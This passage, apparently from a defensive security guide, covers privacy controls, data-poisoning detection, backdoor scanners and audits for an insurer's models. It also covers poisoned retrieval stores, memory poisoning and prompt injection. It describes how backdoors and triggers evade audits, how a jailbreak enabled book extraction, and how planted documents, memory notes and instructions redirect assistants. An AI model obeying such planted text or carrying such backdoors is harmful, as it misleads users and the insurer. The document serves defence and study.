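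Masking replaces sensitive details with invented but realistic ones, as the NSA guidance suggests. If the insurer always gives a claimant the same invented name, the model can still learn which letters belong together. Names are harder to find than phone numbers because they have no fixed format. For the discharge reports, Szep and colleagues combined search patterns, a language model and manual checks. Masking can't hide information that is sensitive in itself, such as a plan to close a branch or the insurer's rules for choosing whom to investigate.

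### Separate models by access level

When the sensitive content is the reason for training, the insurer can restrict who uses the model. Bhatt and colleagues propose a strict rule that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to open every document in its fine-tuning data. *A Survey of Data Security* (Roy, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) describes an older military version of this idea, in which nobody may write information into an object with a lower security level. Under that rule, an assistant trained on investigation letters needs a security level at least as high as that of the letters.

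Suppose the insurer has 20,000 documents. All staff may read 6,000 of them, 400 claims handlers may read 9,000 more, and the ten investigators, who are also handlers, may read everything.

| Model for | People | Documents it can train on | People × documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 3,000 | 6,000 | 18 million |
| Claims handlers | 400 | 15,000 | 6 million |
| Investigators | 10 | 20,000 | 0.2 million |

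If an administrator doesn't say who the model is for, the method of Bhatt and colleagues looks for the combination with the highest product in the last column. Finding the true maximum is impractical for large collections, so the version in Microsoft's Copilot Tuning starts from existing permission lists. At the insurer, it would choose the model for all staff, which contains the least information about claims. An administrator who wants a useful claims assistant would do better to name the group that will use it.

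The rule prevents leaks to people without permission, provided the permissions are right and the base model contains nothing private. But if a handler later loses access to even one file, the insurer must stop that person from using the model or retrain it without the file.

A cheaper approach is to keep one base model and train an adapter, a small set of added weights, for each access level. Ordinary software then selects which adapter to load for each user. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) notes that all the adapters need maintenance. Training a single model on everything and teaching it to refuse by role is simpler but less secure. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) compared several ways of doing this and found that models still wrongly granted access and refused people who had permission.

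### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let M be a randomised training method, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. Outcomes include the trained model and anything that someone could learn by querying it. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the factor is about 2.7, so if the model has a one in a million chance of revealing a certain fact when trained without a claimant's letter, the chance is at most about 2.7 in a million when trained with it.

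The usual method for training a model to reveal less of its training data clips each example's gradient to a maximum length at each step, so that no record can move the weights very far. It then adds random noise to hide the remaining influence.

The guarantee weakens quickly for groups of records. Changing ten records one after another multiplies the factor ten times, so for k records it becomes

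$$e^{k\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 1 and ten records, the multiplier is 22,026, so a chance of one in a million could rise to 2.2%. A guarantee for single letters therefore gives little protection to a claimant who wrote ten, or to a confidential plan that appears in a hundred documents. The insurer could treat all of one person's letters as a single record, but this requires more noise. Bhatt and colleagues argue that protecting large groups of documents this way would make a model useless. Differential privacy is also a weak guarantee against poisoning, because its limit on the effect of one bad record loosens with each record added, and an attacker can coordinate fifty or more.

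These limits describe the worst case, which real attacks may not reach. Che (2026) proves in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that, for one measure of memorisation, the simple group bound for duplicated records is never reached. In the experiment by Noor and colleagues, ε was 5, so the factor for a value with fifty copies was e²⁵⁰, a number with 109 digits. This made the guarantee for such values meaningless, yet their attacks extracted nothing. The table shows the share of all values that the attacks extracted, along with accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

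| Model | Extracted, ordinary training | Extracted, clipping only | Extracted, differential privacy | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, clipping only | Accuracy, differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.6% | 15.2% | 0% | 78.8% | 80.7% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.7% | 28.8% | 0% | 86.5% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.3% | 9.1% | 0% | 74.6% | 78.3% | 58.0% |
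| VaultGemma 1B | 5.4% | 4.5% | 0% | 54.1% | 63.9% | 32.4% |

The sentence test has three possible answers, so VaultGemma's 32.4% is no better than guessing. Some of the loss may be avoidable. Szep and colleagues report that differentially private training often needs larger batches, higher learning rates and more time, but Noor and colleagues used the same settings for every method. Clipping alone barely reduced accuracy, but it only delayed extraction in Llama, where every value was still extracted with fifty copies.

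VaultGemma's developers used differential privacy in pretraining, which protected the pretraining data. But after ordinary fine-tuning, the model reproduced 45.8% of the values that appeared fifty times in the fine-tuning data. A buyer should assume that a base model labelled "differentially private" offers no protection for the records they fine-tune it on.

### Withholding and filtering answers

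A developer can also train a model to withhold personal details. In the tests by Szep and colleagues, preference training and a method for unlearning selected names generally balanced privacy and task performance more consistently than differential privacy did. But a model that no longer reveals a detail may still retain it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sleeping Secrets* that, of the email addresses a model had once learned, the share that could be recovered rose by 6 to 21 percentage points after further fine-tuning.

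The last control is an output filter, which can block anything that looks like an account number or any value on a list of secrets. It can't detect whether an answer came from a document the user isn't allowed to open, and it will usually miss a paraphrase. A daily limit on each user's questions slows the extraction of text that takes many attempts, but it doesn't protect a phone number that the model reveals on the first attempt. At 200 questions a day, 100,000 attempts would take one user 500 days, though several users could share the work.

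### How serious extraction is in practice

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that extraction is serious. In August and September 2025, the researchers tried to extract books from four commercial systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word after they bypassed its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% without a bypass, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%. Most experiments with other books yielded 10% or less. The researchers mainly chose books that another model was known to have memorised, and newer systems may behave differently.

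By contrast, the study by Luo and colleagues is the strongest evidence that models rarely reveal personal details from the web. The models they tested were smaller and older than those commercial systems, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

Part of the dispute is about measurement. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole (2026)* reports that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, that the prompts contained detailed summaries which could give away the wording, and that the study lacked a comparison with unseen text. Cooper co-authored the *Harry Potter* experiment and does not dispute extraction in general. Cooper also accepts that the study's longest matches, of several hundred consecutive words, are real extraction.

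The two sides' results are compatible, because a famous book probably occurs many times in a large web corpus while a private phone number may occur once. The insurer's letters fall between these cases. Its fine-tuning dataset is small, the same claimants and account numbers recur in it, and the staff who use the assistant know how such letters usually begin. The insurer's situation is therefore closer to the experiment by Noor and colleagues than to the one by Luo and colleagues, so low extraction rates for web data shouldn't reassure it. For the investigation letters, giving the ten investigators a separate model would be safer than filtering the answers of an assistant that all staff can use.

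## Screening the data and auditing the trained model

A separate model for the investigators would keep their letters from other staff, but it would still learn from any false statements in those letters. Signatures and hashes don't prevent this, because they only show who submitted a record and that nobody has changed it since. To catch bad records that arrived through the proper channels, a team has to examine the records before training or the model afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that prevention is often more effective than detection for data risks, and published detection rates mostly support this.

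### Rules, duplicates and anomaly scores

The simplest filters are fixed rules. A program can reject claims with impossible dates, text in the wrong language or pages from known propaganda sites. It can also compare how often each word occurs in a new dataset and in a trusted one, then flag records containing words that are suspiciously common in the new one. A search for near-duplicates splits each text into short runs of words and flags texts that share most of them. This works against an attacker who fills in one template many times, but not against one who rewords every copy.

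In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried a word-frequency filter on a conventional backdoor dataset in which every poisoned record contained the same odd word. The filter found all the poisoned records and flagged no clean ones. On a different, unpoisoned dataset, it flagged 3.6% of the records.

Anomaly scores measure how far something lies from the usual range. The simplest is

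$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where x is the observed value, μ the average and σ the standard deviation. The choice of what to measure matters more than the formula. Each of the repair shop's sixty claims looks like any other small claim, so scoring single claims would find nothing. The number of claims per shop is more revealing.

Suppose a typical shop sends three small claims a month, arriving independently, so the standard deviation is √3, or about 1.7. Sixty extra claims in one month score 35. Spread over a year, they add five a month, and a month with eight claims scores 2.9. An honest shop has eight or more claims in about 1.2% of months by chance, so among 2,000 shops, a threshold low enough to catch the attack would also flag about 24 honest shops every month. Yearly totals separate attacked shops from honest ones much better. The yearly average is 36 and the standard deviation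 is 6, so a shop with 96 claims scores 10. But by the end of the year, the classifier has trained on the false labels for months. An honest shop that has grown quickly will also look the same as an attacked one.

### Review by a language model

A language model can read every record and judge whether it looks suspicious, which no fixed rule can do. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, a model asked to look for suspicious themes also found all the poisoned records in the conventional backdoor, but it wrongly flagged 6.0% of the other records, some of which contained harmful text unrelated to the backdoor. On the dataset without poison, it flagged 7.8% of records.

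The reviewing model did much better when given a full description of the attack. It removed every poisoned record from two subtler datasets and wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of clean records. The word-frequency filter, which the researchers had tuned to the attack, caught every poisoned record in one of these datasets and none in the other. Real defenders seldom have such a description, so the reviewing model's results are an upper limit on what a company should expect.

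Having a model read every document is also slow, because ten million documents of 1,680 tokens each come to about 17 billion tokens. A document could contain a prompt injection, so the reviewing model should have no tools and return only a score.

### Spectral signatures

Some poison looks harmless to a reader but stands out in the numbers that a model computes from it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) introduced a way to find such poison and used it to clean image datasets. The method has six steps:

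1. Train a model on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all the records with one label and run them through the model. For each record j, save its representation h_j, the list of numbers that an intermediate layer computes.
3. Calculate the average representation and subtract it from each h_j.
4. Find the direction v₁ in which the results vary most, known as the top singular vector.
5. Score each record by its distance from the average in that direction.
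6. Remove the records with the highest scores, do the same for the other labels, and train a new model on what is left.

With h̄ for the average, the score in step 5 is

$$s_j = \big((h_j - \bar{h}) \cdot v_1\big)^2$$

Squaring removes the sign, which has no meaning because v₁ could equally well point the opposite way.

The method works if the poisoned records share a feature that the model has learned to rely on. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that when a model learns to connect a trigger with a label, the representations of records with the trigger become more like one another and less like those of clean records. The records with that label then form two groups. As described in the original paper, the method requires the averages of these groups to be far apart relative to the variation within each group.

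A rough calculation shows how far. Suppose poison makes up a share ε of the records with one label, and the averages of the two groups are a distance d apart. The gap adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between them. If σ² is the largest variance of the clean records in any direction, then v₁ points towards the poison roughly when

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,d^2 > \sigma^2$$

With 5% poison, d must be about 4.6 times σ. With 1%, it must be 10 times σ. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on code models that succeeded every time with 1% of the data poisoned. The repair shop's sixty claims make up 0.06%, so d must be about 41 times σ. Because these claims have no trigger, the classifier would probably not represent them so differently. A batch of genuine claims from one hailstorm might well score higher than they would.

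The method also requires a full training run before any cleaning, which is practical for the insurer's classifier but not for a large language model. Pretraining text has no labels to group it by either.

Draganov and colleagues found that none of eleven data-level defences, including spectral signatures and a fully informed reviewing model, reliably removed the poison they studied. The poison's strength depended on its share of the dataset rather than the number of poisoned records. Audits of the trained model sometimes detected the poisoning.

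### What a 95% filter leaves behind

Suppose a filter catches 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and a company applies it to 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. The filter catches about 238 of these and misses about 12. It also flags about 100,000 clean documents, because there are so many of them. If π is the share of documents that are poisoned, t the share of poison that the filter catches and f the share of clean documents that it flags, then the share of flagged documents that are really poisoned is

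$$\frac{t\,\pi}{t\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

This comes to 0.24%, or about one in 420. The same filter is far more useful on a smaller dataset with a higher share of poisoned examples, such as a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, 90 of them poisoned.

| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Documents or examples | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Poisoned | 250 | 90 |
| Poisoned and flagged | About 238 | About 86 |
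| Clean but flagged | About 100,000 | About 99 |
| Poisoned and missed | About 12 | 4 or 5 |
| Poisoned share of everything flagged | 0.24% | 46% |

One person could read the 185 flagged fine-tuning examples in an afternoon, but reading the flagged pretraining documents at a minute each would take about ten months. The company could instead delete those documents unread and lose only 1% of its data. It should look at a sample first, because filters may flag dialects, rare languages or unusual subjects more often than other text, and deleting the flagged documents would then remove most of what the model could learn about them.

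The remaining poison looks too scarce for the attacks with known thresholds. Twelve documents are fewer than the 100 that failed to create the gibberish backdoor, and four or five examples are far fewer than the 50 to 90 needed in fine-tuning. General loss of quality depends instead on the share of poison in the data. Removing 95% of the poison would cut that loss by 95% if the loss is proportional to the share, but by only 78% if it grows with the square root of the share, as the theory of Halder and colleagues allows when data is scarce.

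An attacker who expects the filter can add more poisoned documents. If the filter catches 95% of them, the attacker must add 5,000 for 250 to remain, which is 20 times as many as without the filter. This is a useful obstacle if the attacker has to plant comments one at a time on other people's websites, but it helps little if the attacker supplies the whole dataset.

The calculation also assumes that each poisoned document independently has a 5% chance of escaping a filter with a 95% detection rate. Documents from one attacker tend to resemble each other, so they are more likely to pass or fail together. A filter that fails completely against one attack in twenty and works perfectly against the others still averages 95%, but all 250 documents get through in the attack it misses. An attacker with a copy of the filter can keep revising the documents until they pass. A company should therefore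 ask for the detection rate on each type of attack and keep the exact filter settings private.

### Partition the data and take a vote

Every filter misses some poisoned data, so a team can also train in a way that limits the effect of what remains. For example, it can split the data into 100 parts, train a separate model on each part, and have the models vote on every new case. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists work of this kind by Levine and Feizi (2021) among the defences that act during training.

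A fixed rule, such as a hash of the record, must assign each record to a part, because otherwise adding one record could move others to different parts. With a fixed rule, an added record can affect only one model. In the worst case, it makes that model switch from the winning answer to the runner-up.

If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, and m models switch, the winner still wins as long as

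$$n_1 - m > n_2 + m, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad m < \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}$$

With 70 votes against 30, 19 poisoned records can't change the answer, whatever they contain. Twenty could produce a 50–50 tie, which the tie rule would decide, and 21 could reverse the vote. Replacing a record counts as one removal and one addition, so it may affect two models. The guarantee applies to each case separately, and a case that splits the models 52 to 48 has almost no protection.

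Dividing the insurer's 100,000 claims among 100 models would give each model 1,000, which may be enough to learn the general signs of fraud. But the repair shop originally had only 40 claims. On average, about 33 of the models would get any of them. The other 67 would be trained on none of the shop's claims, so the vote would probably clear the shop even without an attack. Sixty false claims are also too many for 100 models to tolerate, since even a unanimous vote withstands only 49.

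Putting all the records from one user or annotator into the same part makes the guarantee apply to contributors instead of individual records. A vote of 70 to 30 then withstands 19 dishonest contributors, no matter how many records each one adds. This suits user feedback and purchased labels, provided one person can't open many accounts, but not the repair shops, because only one model would learn anything about each shop.

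Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data is a poor fit for large language models. If the text were split 100 ways, each model would be much worse, and each answer would require running all 100. The models would also word their answers differently, so there would be no identical answers to count. Voting on each token separately would solve that, but then the guarantee would have to hold for every token in the answer. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would also need at least 501 models that all agreed.

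The worst case is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that one poisoned document is enough to take over a model. If an attacker's 250 documents were spread over 100 models, each model would get two or three, probably too few to create the gibberish backdoor in any of them. This may not hold for every attack, but it suggests that splitting data helps more in practice than the proof guarantees.

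The Australian Signals Directorate describes a less demanding version, in which a team trains several models on different subsets and investigates when one gives different results from the others. This provides no guarantee, but the insurer could do it with five classifiers and use the disagreements to choose claims for a second look.

### Testing the model's behaviour

After training, the team can test whether the model does anything it shouldn't. Ordinary accuracy tests reveal little about a backdoor, but targeted ones can find other kinds of poison. In one audit, Draganov and colleagues asked the suspect model direct questions about its preferences and used a second language model to judge the answers. The second model flagged 100% of the evaluations of a poisoned model as suspicious, and 30% of those of a clean one. An automated auditing tool that questioned the models at length hardly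 distinguished them. Direct questions were much less effective when the unwanted behaviour depended on a trigger.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model gives the auditor a better starting point. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) made this comparison for 216 poisoned models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. Between 10 and 50 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones made a model insert a name or sentence chosen by the attacker whenever it did one particular task, such as writing dialogue. The attack used no trigger phrase that an auditor could search for.

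In their audit, the researchers first gave both models prompts from 141 tasks and measured how much the models' next-token predictions differed. For the three tasks with the largest differences, they collected answers from both models and looked for new phrases that recurred in the fine-tuned model's answers. They counted a phrase as a detection if it appeared in at least 60% of those answers. They report that detection became more likely as the attack became more effective, with few false alarms on clean models.

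With a 60% threshold, a model that praised one repair shop in half its answers would pass. The method also finds only what fine-tuning added, because the two models won't differ if the base model has the same bias. The auditor's list of tasks must include the one the attacker chose, so a company should add tasks from its own work to any standard list.

Known backdoors are easier to detect when they activate. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a method that compares the meaning of a model's answers with a safe baseline and checks its replies to extra questions with known answers. The paper reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms, so all the errors were misses. If half the test inputs contained the trigger, the method missed 15% of those. This kind of test can detect a backdoor only after someone has supplied the trigger.

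The team should run whichever test it chooses on the final model, because the results of Clarke and colleagues mean that a trial model trained on only one supplier's data can look clean.

### Probing internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its answers. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results:

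$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here h is the list of activations, and w and b come from training the probe on two kinds of examples. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used linear probes to detect when a test model's backdoor was active. The probes had an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random input with the trigger scored higher than a random one without it more than 99% of the time. The examples used to train the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, so a defender could build such a probe without knowing either.

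But the probe gives a warning only when the trigger appears, so it is better suited to monitoring a running system than to approving a model beforehand. If the threshold gives 1% false alarms and one request in a million contains the trigger, the system raises about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. Blocking every flagged request would inconvenience one user in a hundred, but asking a person to approve flagged payments could be acceptable.

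*LLM Forensics (2026)* used features extracted from the activations of models with 1 and 8 billion weights to separate inputs with a trigger from those without one. The separation was almost perfect, but the researchers knew the triggers in advance. They also found that a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour, so removing that feature may leave the backdoor working.

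Finding the trigger for a known behaviour is harder. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knew what the backdoored model would do, and used the model's internals to try to find the circumstances that would cause it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Scanners that search for triggers

Testing every possible trigger is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search by exploiting memorisation. The backdoored models in the paper had memorised the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones, so the scanner could extract candidate triggers from the models themselves.

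The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and generates 510 outputs with different settings. Some of these outputs repeat training examples.
2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in the outputs.
3. It places each fragment before ordinary questions and measures three things: how little attention the model pays to the fragment while processing the question, how predictable the answer becomes, and how much the answer differs from the usual one. It keeps the ten fragments that look most like triggers.
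4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. It also doesn't need the training data or a clean copy of the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion weights. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output (88%) and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but a sample that small is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21% at the 95% confidence level. On one family of 8-billion-weight models, the scanner detected 83% of fixed-output backdoors, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan. Both had reported better results in their own papers, which is a reason to expect Microsoft's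 figures to fall in outside tests too.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides some outside evidence for this. It examined a backdoor that responded to a style of writing about a subject instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 random outputs from the model had anything to do with the backdoor. This tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step. Poison without a trigger is a further problem. Sun and colleagues point out that methods that reconstruct a trigger assume that a particular word or sequence of words activates the behaviour. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) likewise argues that searching for a trigger is inapplicable to such poison.

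Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several limits of its scanner, which needs the model's files, works best when the backdoor always produces the same output, and may miss other types of backdoor. The company recommends it as one component among several. The insurer doesn't have its language model's files, so it would have to ask the supplier for the scan results.

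*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of search methods, used about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion weights. It assumed a defender who has the weights and knows which harmful behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. The simplest method tried about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, and ranked them by how often each caused the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that built a trigger step by step never recovered the real one, and instead found jailbreaks, which are general-purpose inputs that get round a model's restrictions.

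The list always included the real trigger, so the test measures how well a defender would recognise it, not how likely they would be to think of it. Even recognising it was sometimes impossible. In one model that was supposed to label harmful requests as unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also made it answer "safe", so ranking first didn't distinguish the trigger from the rest. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in any case. They also found that measuring how strongly each token suppresses the model's normal response removed most of the misleading candidates. But they conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also didn't test triggers that depend on the model's wider situation, which they consider the most dangerous kind.

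### What a clean audit means

A clean result lowers the probability that a model has a backdoor, by an amount that depends on how many backdoors the audit would miss. If p is the probability beforehand, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability after a clean result is

$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a model from an unknown publisher has a backdoor. With Microsoft's detection rate of 88% and no false alarms, a clean scan lowers this to about 1.3%. But that detection rate applies only to backdoors with a fixed trigger and output. If half of the backdoors the company worries about are of a kind the scanner never finds, the overall detection rate is 44%, and a clean scan lowers the probability only to about 6%. If the attacker has tested the model against the same scanner, a clean scan may hardly lower it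 at all.

A clean audit therefore means only that these tests found no sign of these types of backdoor in the file, and the model may still be poisoned. The result applies only to the version tested, so the auditor should record the file's hash and repeat the audit after any fine-tuning.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that the effectiveness of security tools for AI can be hard to verify. A company can partly test a tool by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of its model and giving the auditor both the copy and the real model. A clean result for the real model means little if the audit misses the planted backdoor. If the audit finds it, the company at least knows that the tool can detect a backdoor in that kind of model. The insurer could train such a copy of its classifier in one night, using deliberately mislabelled claims from one shop.

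### Choosing a defence

The choice of checks depends on who might attack, how large the model is and how much the company can spend. Low effort means a few days of one person's work, medium effort means extra training runs or a specialist audit, and high effort means a permanent team.

| Likely attacker | Model | Budget | Where to start | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or partners who submit records | Small classifier | Low | Anomaly scores per contributor, over months as well as days | Slow growth that looks like ordinary business |
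| A few dishonest users or annotators | Small classifier | Medium | Hidden checks, then partition by contributor and vote | Cases where the vote is close |
| Supplier of fine-tuning data | Language model of any size | Low | Word-frequency and duplicate filters, then model review, with people reading everything flagged | Poison that looks like normal text |
| Supplier of fine-tuning data | Language model whose base model is available | Medium | The same filters, then a comparison of the two models on the company's own tasks | Bias in fewer than 60% of answers, or bias already in the base model |
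| Publisher of a downloaded model | Open model of up to 14 billion weights | Medium | Trigger scanner, checked against a planted backdoor | Triggers that aren't fixed phrases |
| Anyone who can write on the web | Large model in pretraining | High | Automated filters that delete without review, tested separately on each type of attack | Documents revised until they pass the filter |
| Supplier of a model available only online | Language model of any size | Low | The company's own behavioural tests, and limits on what the model may do | Any behaviour that the tests don't activate |

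## Securing retrieval, memory and tools

The insurer can't inspect its supplier's language model, but it controls most of what the model reads while in use. Retrieved documents, saved notes and tool output can change the model's answers without any training, so a clean audit of the model doesn't show that these inputs are safe.

### One question through the assistant

Suppose a claims handler asks the insurer's assistant whether the company needs an invoice before it pays a windscreen claim. The system handles the question in five steps:

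1. Search. A program called a retriever turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. It has already done the same for every document in the store.
2. Ranking. The retriever scores each document by how well its embedding matches the question's, and keeps the five with the highest scores.
3. Assembly. Ordinary software joins the assistant's standing instructions, the five documents and the question into one text.
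4. Answer. The model reads that text and writes an answer.
5. Action. The handler acts on the answer, or an agent with access to payments does.

A common score for step 2 is

$$S(Q,T) = f_Q(Q) \cdot f_T(T)$$

where Q is the question, T is a document, and f_Q and f_T compute their embeddings. The author of T and the truth of its contents don't enter the formula.

If the store holds two million short documents and one of them falsely states that no invoice is necessary, that document is 0.00005% of the store. If it is among the five documents retrieved for a question, it makes up a fifth of the retrieved text, and the documents that weren't retrieved have no influence on the answer. Adding another million documents about other subjects would cut the false document's share of the store by a third but wouldn't change the answer. Added documents would help only if they matched the question well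 enough to replace it among the five.

Memory usually works the same way, except that the agent writes the entries. Tool output, such as a web page or the text of a claimant's letter, often skips the ranking and goes straight into the model's input.

### Poisoned document stores

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) made the best-known measurements in *PoisonedRAG*. They chose 100 factual questions for each of three public collections, picked a false answer to each question, and added five passages supporting each false answer. Their attacker could add text but couldn't read the collection or query the retriever or the model.

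| Collection | Documents | Planted share of the five retrieved | False answers, PaLM 2 | False answers, range over eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2.7 million | 96% | 97% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5.2 million | 100% | 99% | 93–99% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8.8 million | 89% | 91% | 89–96% |

Without the attack, the system with PaLM 2 answered 70–83% of the questions correctly. The models tested, which also included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are several generations old.

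A planted passage has to rank highly in retrieval and also lead the model to give the attacker's chosen answer. In two comparison attacks, the added text ranked highly but made no false claim, and the model gave the chosen answer to at most 6% of questions. When passages made the false claim without any special effort to rank highly, the figures were 69%, 100% and 57% on the three collections. An employee who writes a wrong procedure by mistake could therefore have much the same effect as an attacker.

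The attack's passages filled nearly all five places, an advantage that a single false document lacks. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when the planted texts among those retrieved outnumber the texts with the correct answer. The planted texts may not need a majority of the five places, since some retrieved texts may not answer the question at all. On MS-MARCO, the passages without special ranking took only 36% of the places and still changed 57% of the answers. The 36% is an average, and may combine questions where they took every place with others where they took none. The 2025 paper also describes a newer attack in which a planted text changes the answers to related questions too.

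Zou and colleagues tested paraphrasing and a perplexity filter as defences and found both insufficient. The filter probably fell short because a language model had written the false claims in fluent prose. Replacing the retriever didn't help much either, as the attack succeeded 83% to 100% of the time across three different retrievers.

The insurer could limit each author to one of the five places, so that an account with five false documents would supply a fifth of the text instead of all of it. An attacker with several accounts could get round this limit. The limit also doesn't help when only one document answers a question, which is common with internal procedures. For such questions, the retriever should first search a small store of official procedures that few people can edit.

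### Poisoned memory

A false note in memory can affect an agent's work long after the letter or web page it came from is gone. The note does harm only if it is stored in memory, retrieved later and influences what the agent does.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested these stages. Its attacks planted the intended note in the memory of ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 24 of 25 attempts each, and of Kimi-K2.6 in 22 of 25. In separate tests of agents taking actions, the agents retrieved the note in 94–98% of tasks close to the attacker's goal, but in only 13–18% of distant ones. Across all stages combined, the attack succeeded in 3–66% of close tasks and at most 5% of distant ones. A security test that uses general tasks would therefore probably miss the note.

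*MemPoison* (2026) compared ten undefended agents. Their accuracy was 91–97% with clean memory, and poisoned memory shifted 55–67% of responses towards the attacker's target. Poisoned notes from tools or other agents did more damage than those from users. This is bad news for the insurer's payments agent, because nearly everything it could save comes from claimants' letters and attachments.

Some earlier results exaggerated the danger. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that one widely cited attack, which reported getting its entries into memory more than 95% of the time, relied largely on idealised conditions. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), another attack worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent.

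The effect of a poisoned entry also depends on how much authority the system gives it. *Membrane* (2026) describes a safety filter that keeps a memory of past cases. When attackers manipulated the feedback it learned from, at a poisoning rate of 20%, the share of harmful requests that got through rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%. Wrongful refusals rose more, from 10.8% to 15.4%. The filter rarely retrieved the poisoned entries, and a separate check removed 33–40% of those it did retrieve. Even when attackers wrote directly into the memory, no more than 2.5% of harmful requests got through, because the filter treated entries as background information, not rules. These figures come from the system's own developers, who let it learn from clean data before the attack began.

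An agent that saves and retrieves less is safer but also less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that the settings that help agents with long tasks also give attackers more opportunities, and that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory.

There is good evidence that people try this outside laboratories. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 prompts from 31 companies, mostly behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking the button opened the reader's assistant with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were ordinary businesses that wanted assistants to recommend them. The researchers didn't measure how many assistants saved the instruction or whether it changed their advice, and they found the effect varied between assistants and over time.

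### False content and prompt injection

A document that misstates the invoice rule is false content. The model still does the task it was given, but with bad information, and a new employee who read the same document would make the same mistake. A prompt injection changes the task itself. For example, a claimant's letter might include an instruction for the model to mark the claim as checked, which a human reader would find odd and ignore.

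False statements and planted instructions need different defences. A model that never obeyed text in a document would still repeat a false invoice rule, and a fact-checker could not catch a planted instruction, because an instruction is neither true nor false. Zou and colleagues tested both kinds of text on the same questions. Planted instructions produced the attacker's answer to 62%, 93% and 71% of questions on the three collections, less often than false passages did. Much of the difference may come from ranking, because the instructions reached the top five places less often on two of the collections.

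Models don't reliably tell data from instructions because they receive both through the same channel. A conventional database can receive a customer's name separately from the command that stores it, so it never runs the name as a command. Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, adds that developers train these models to follow instructions in ordinary language, and that attackers exploit this ability. A strict rule against following instructions in documents would also block legitimate requests, such as "fill in this form as its notes explain".

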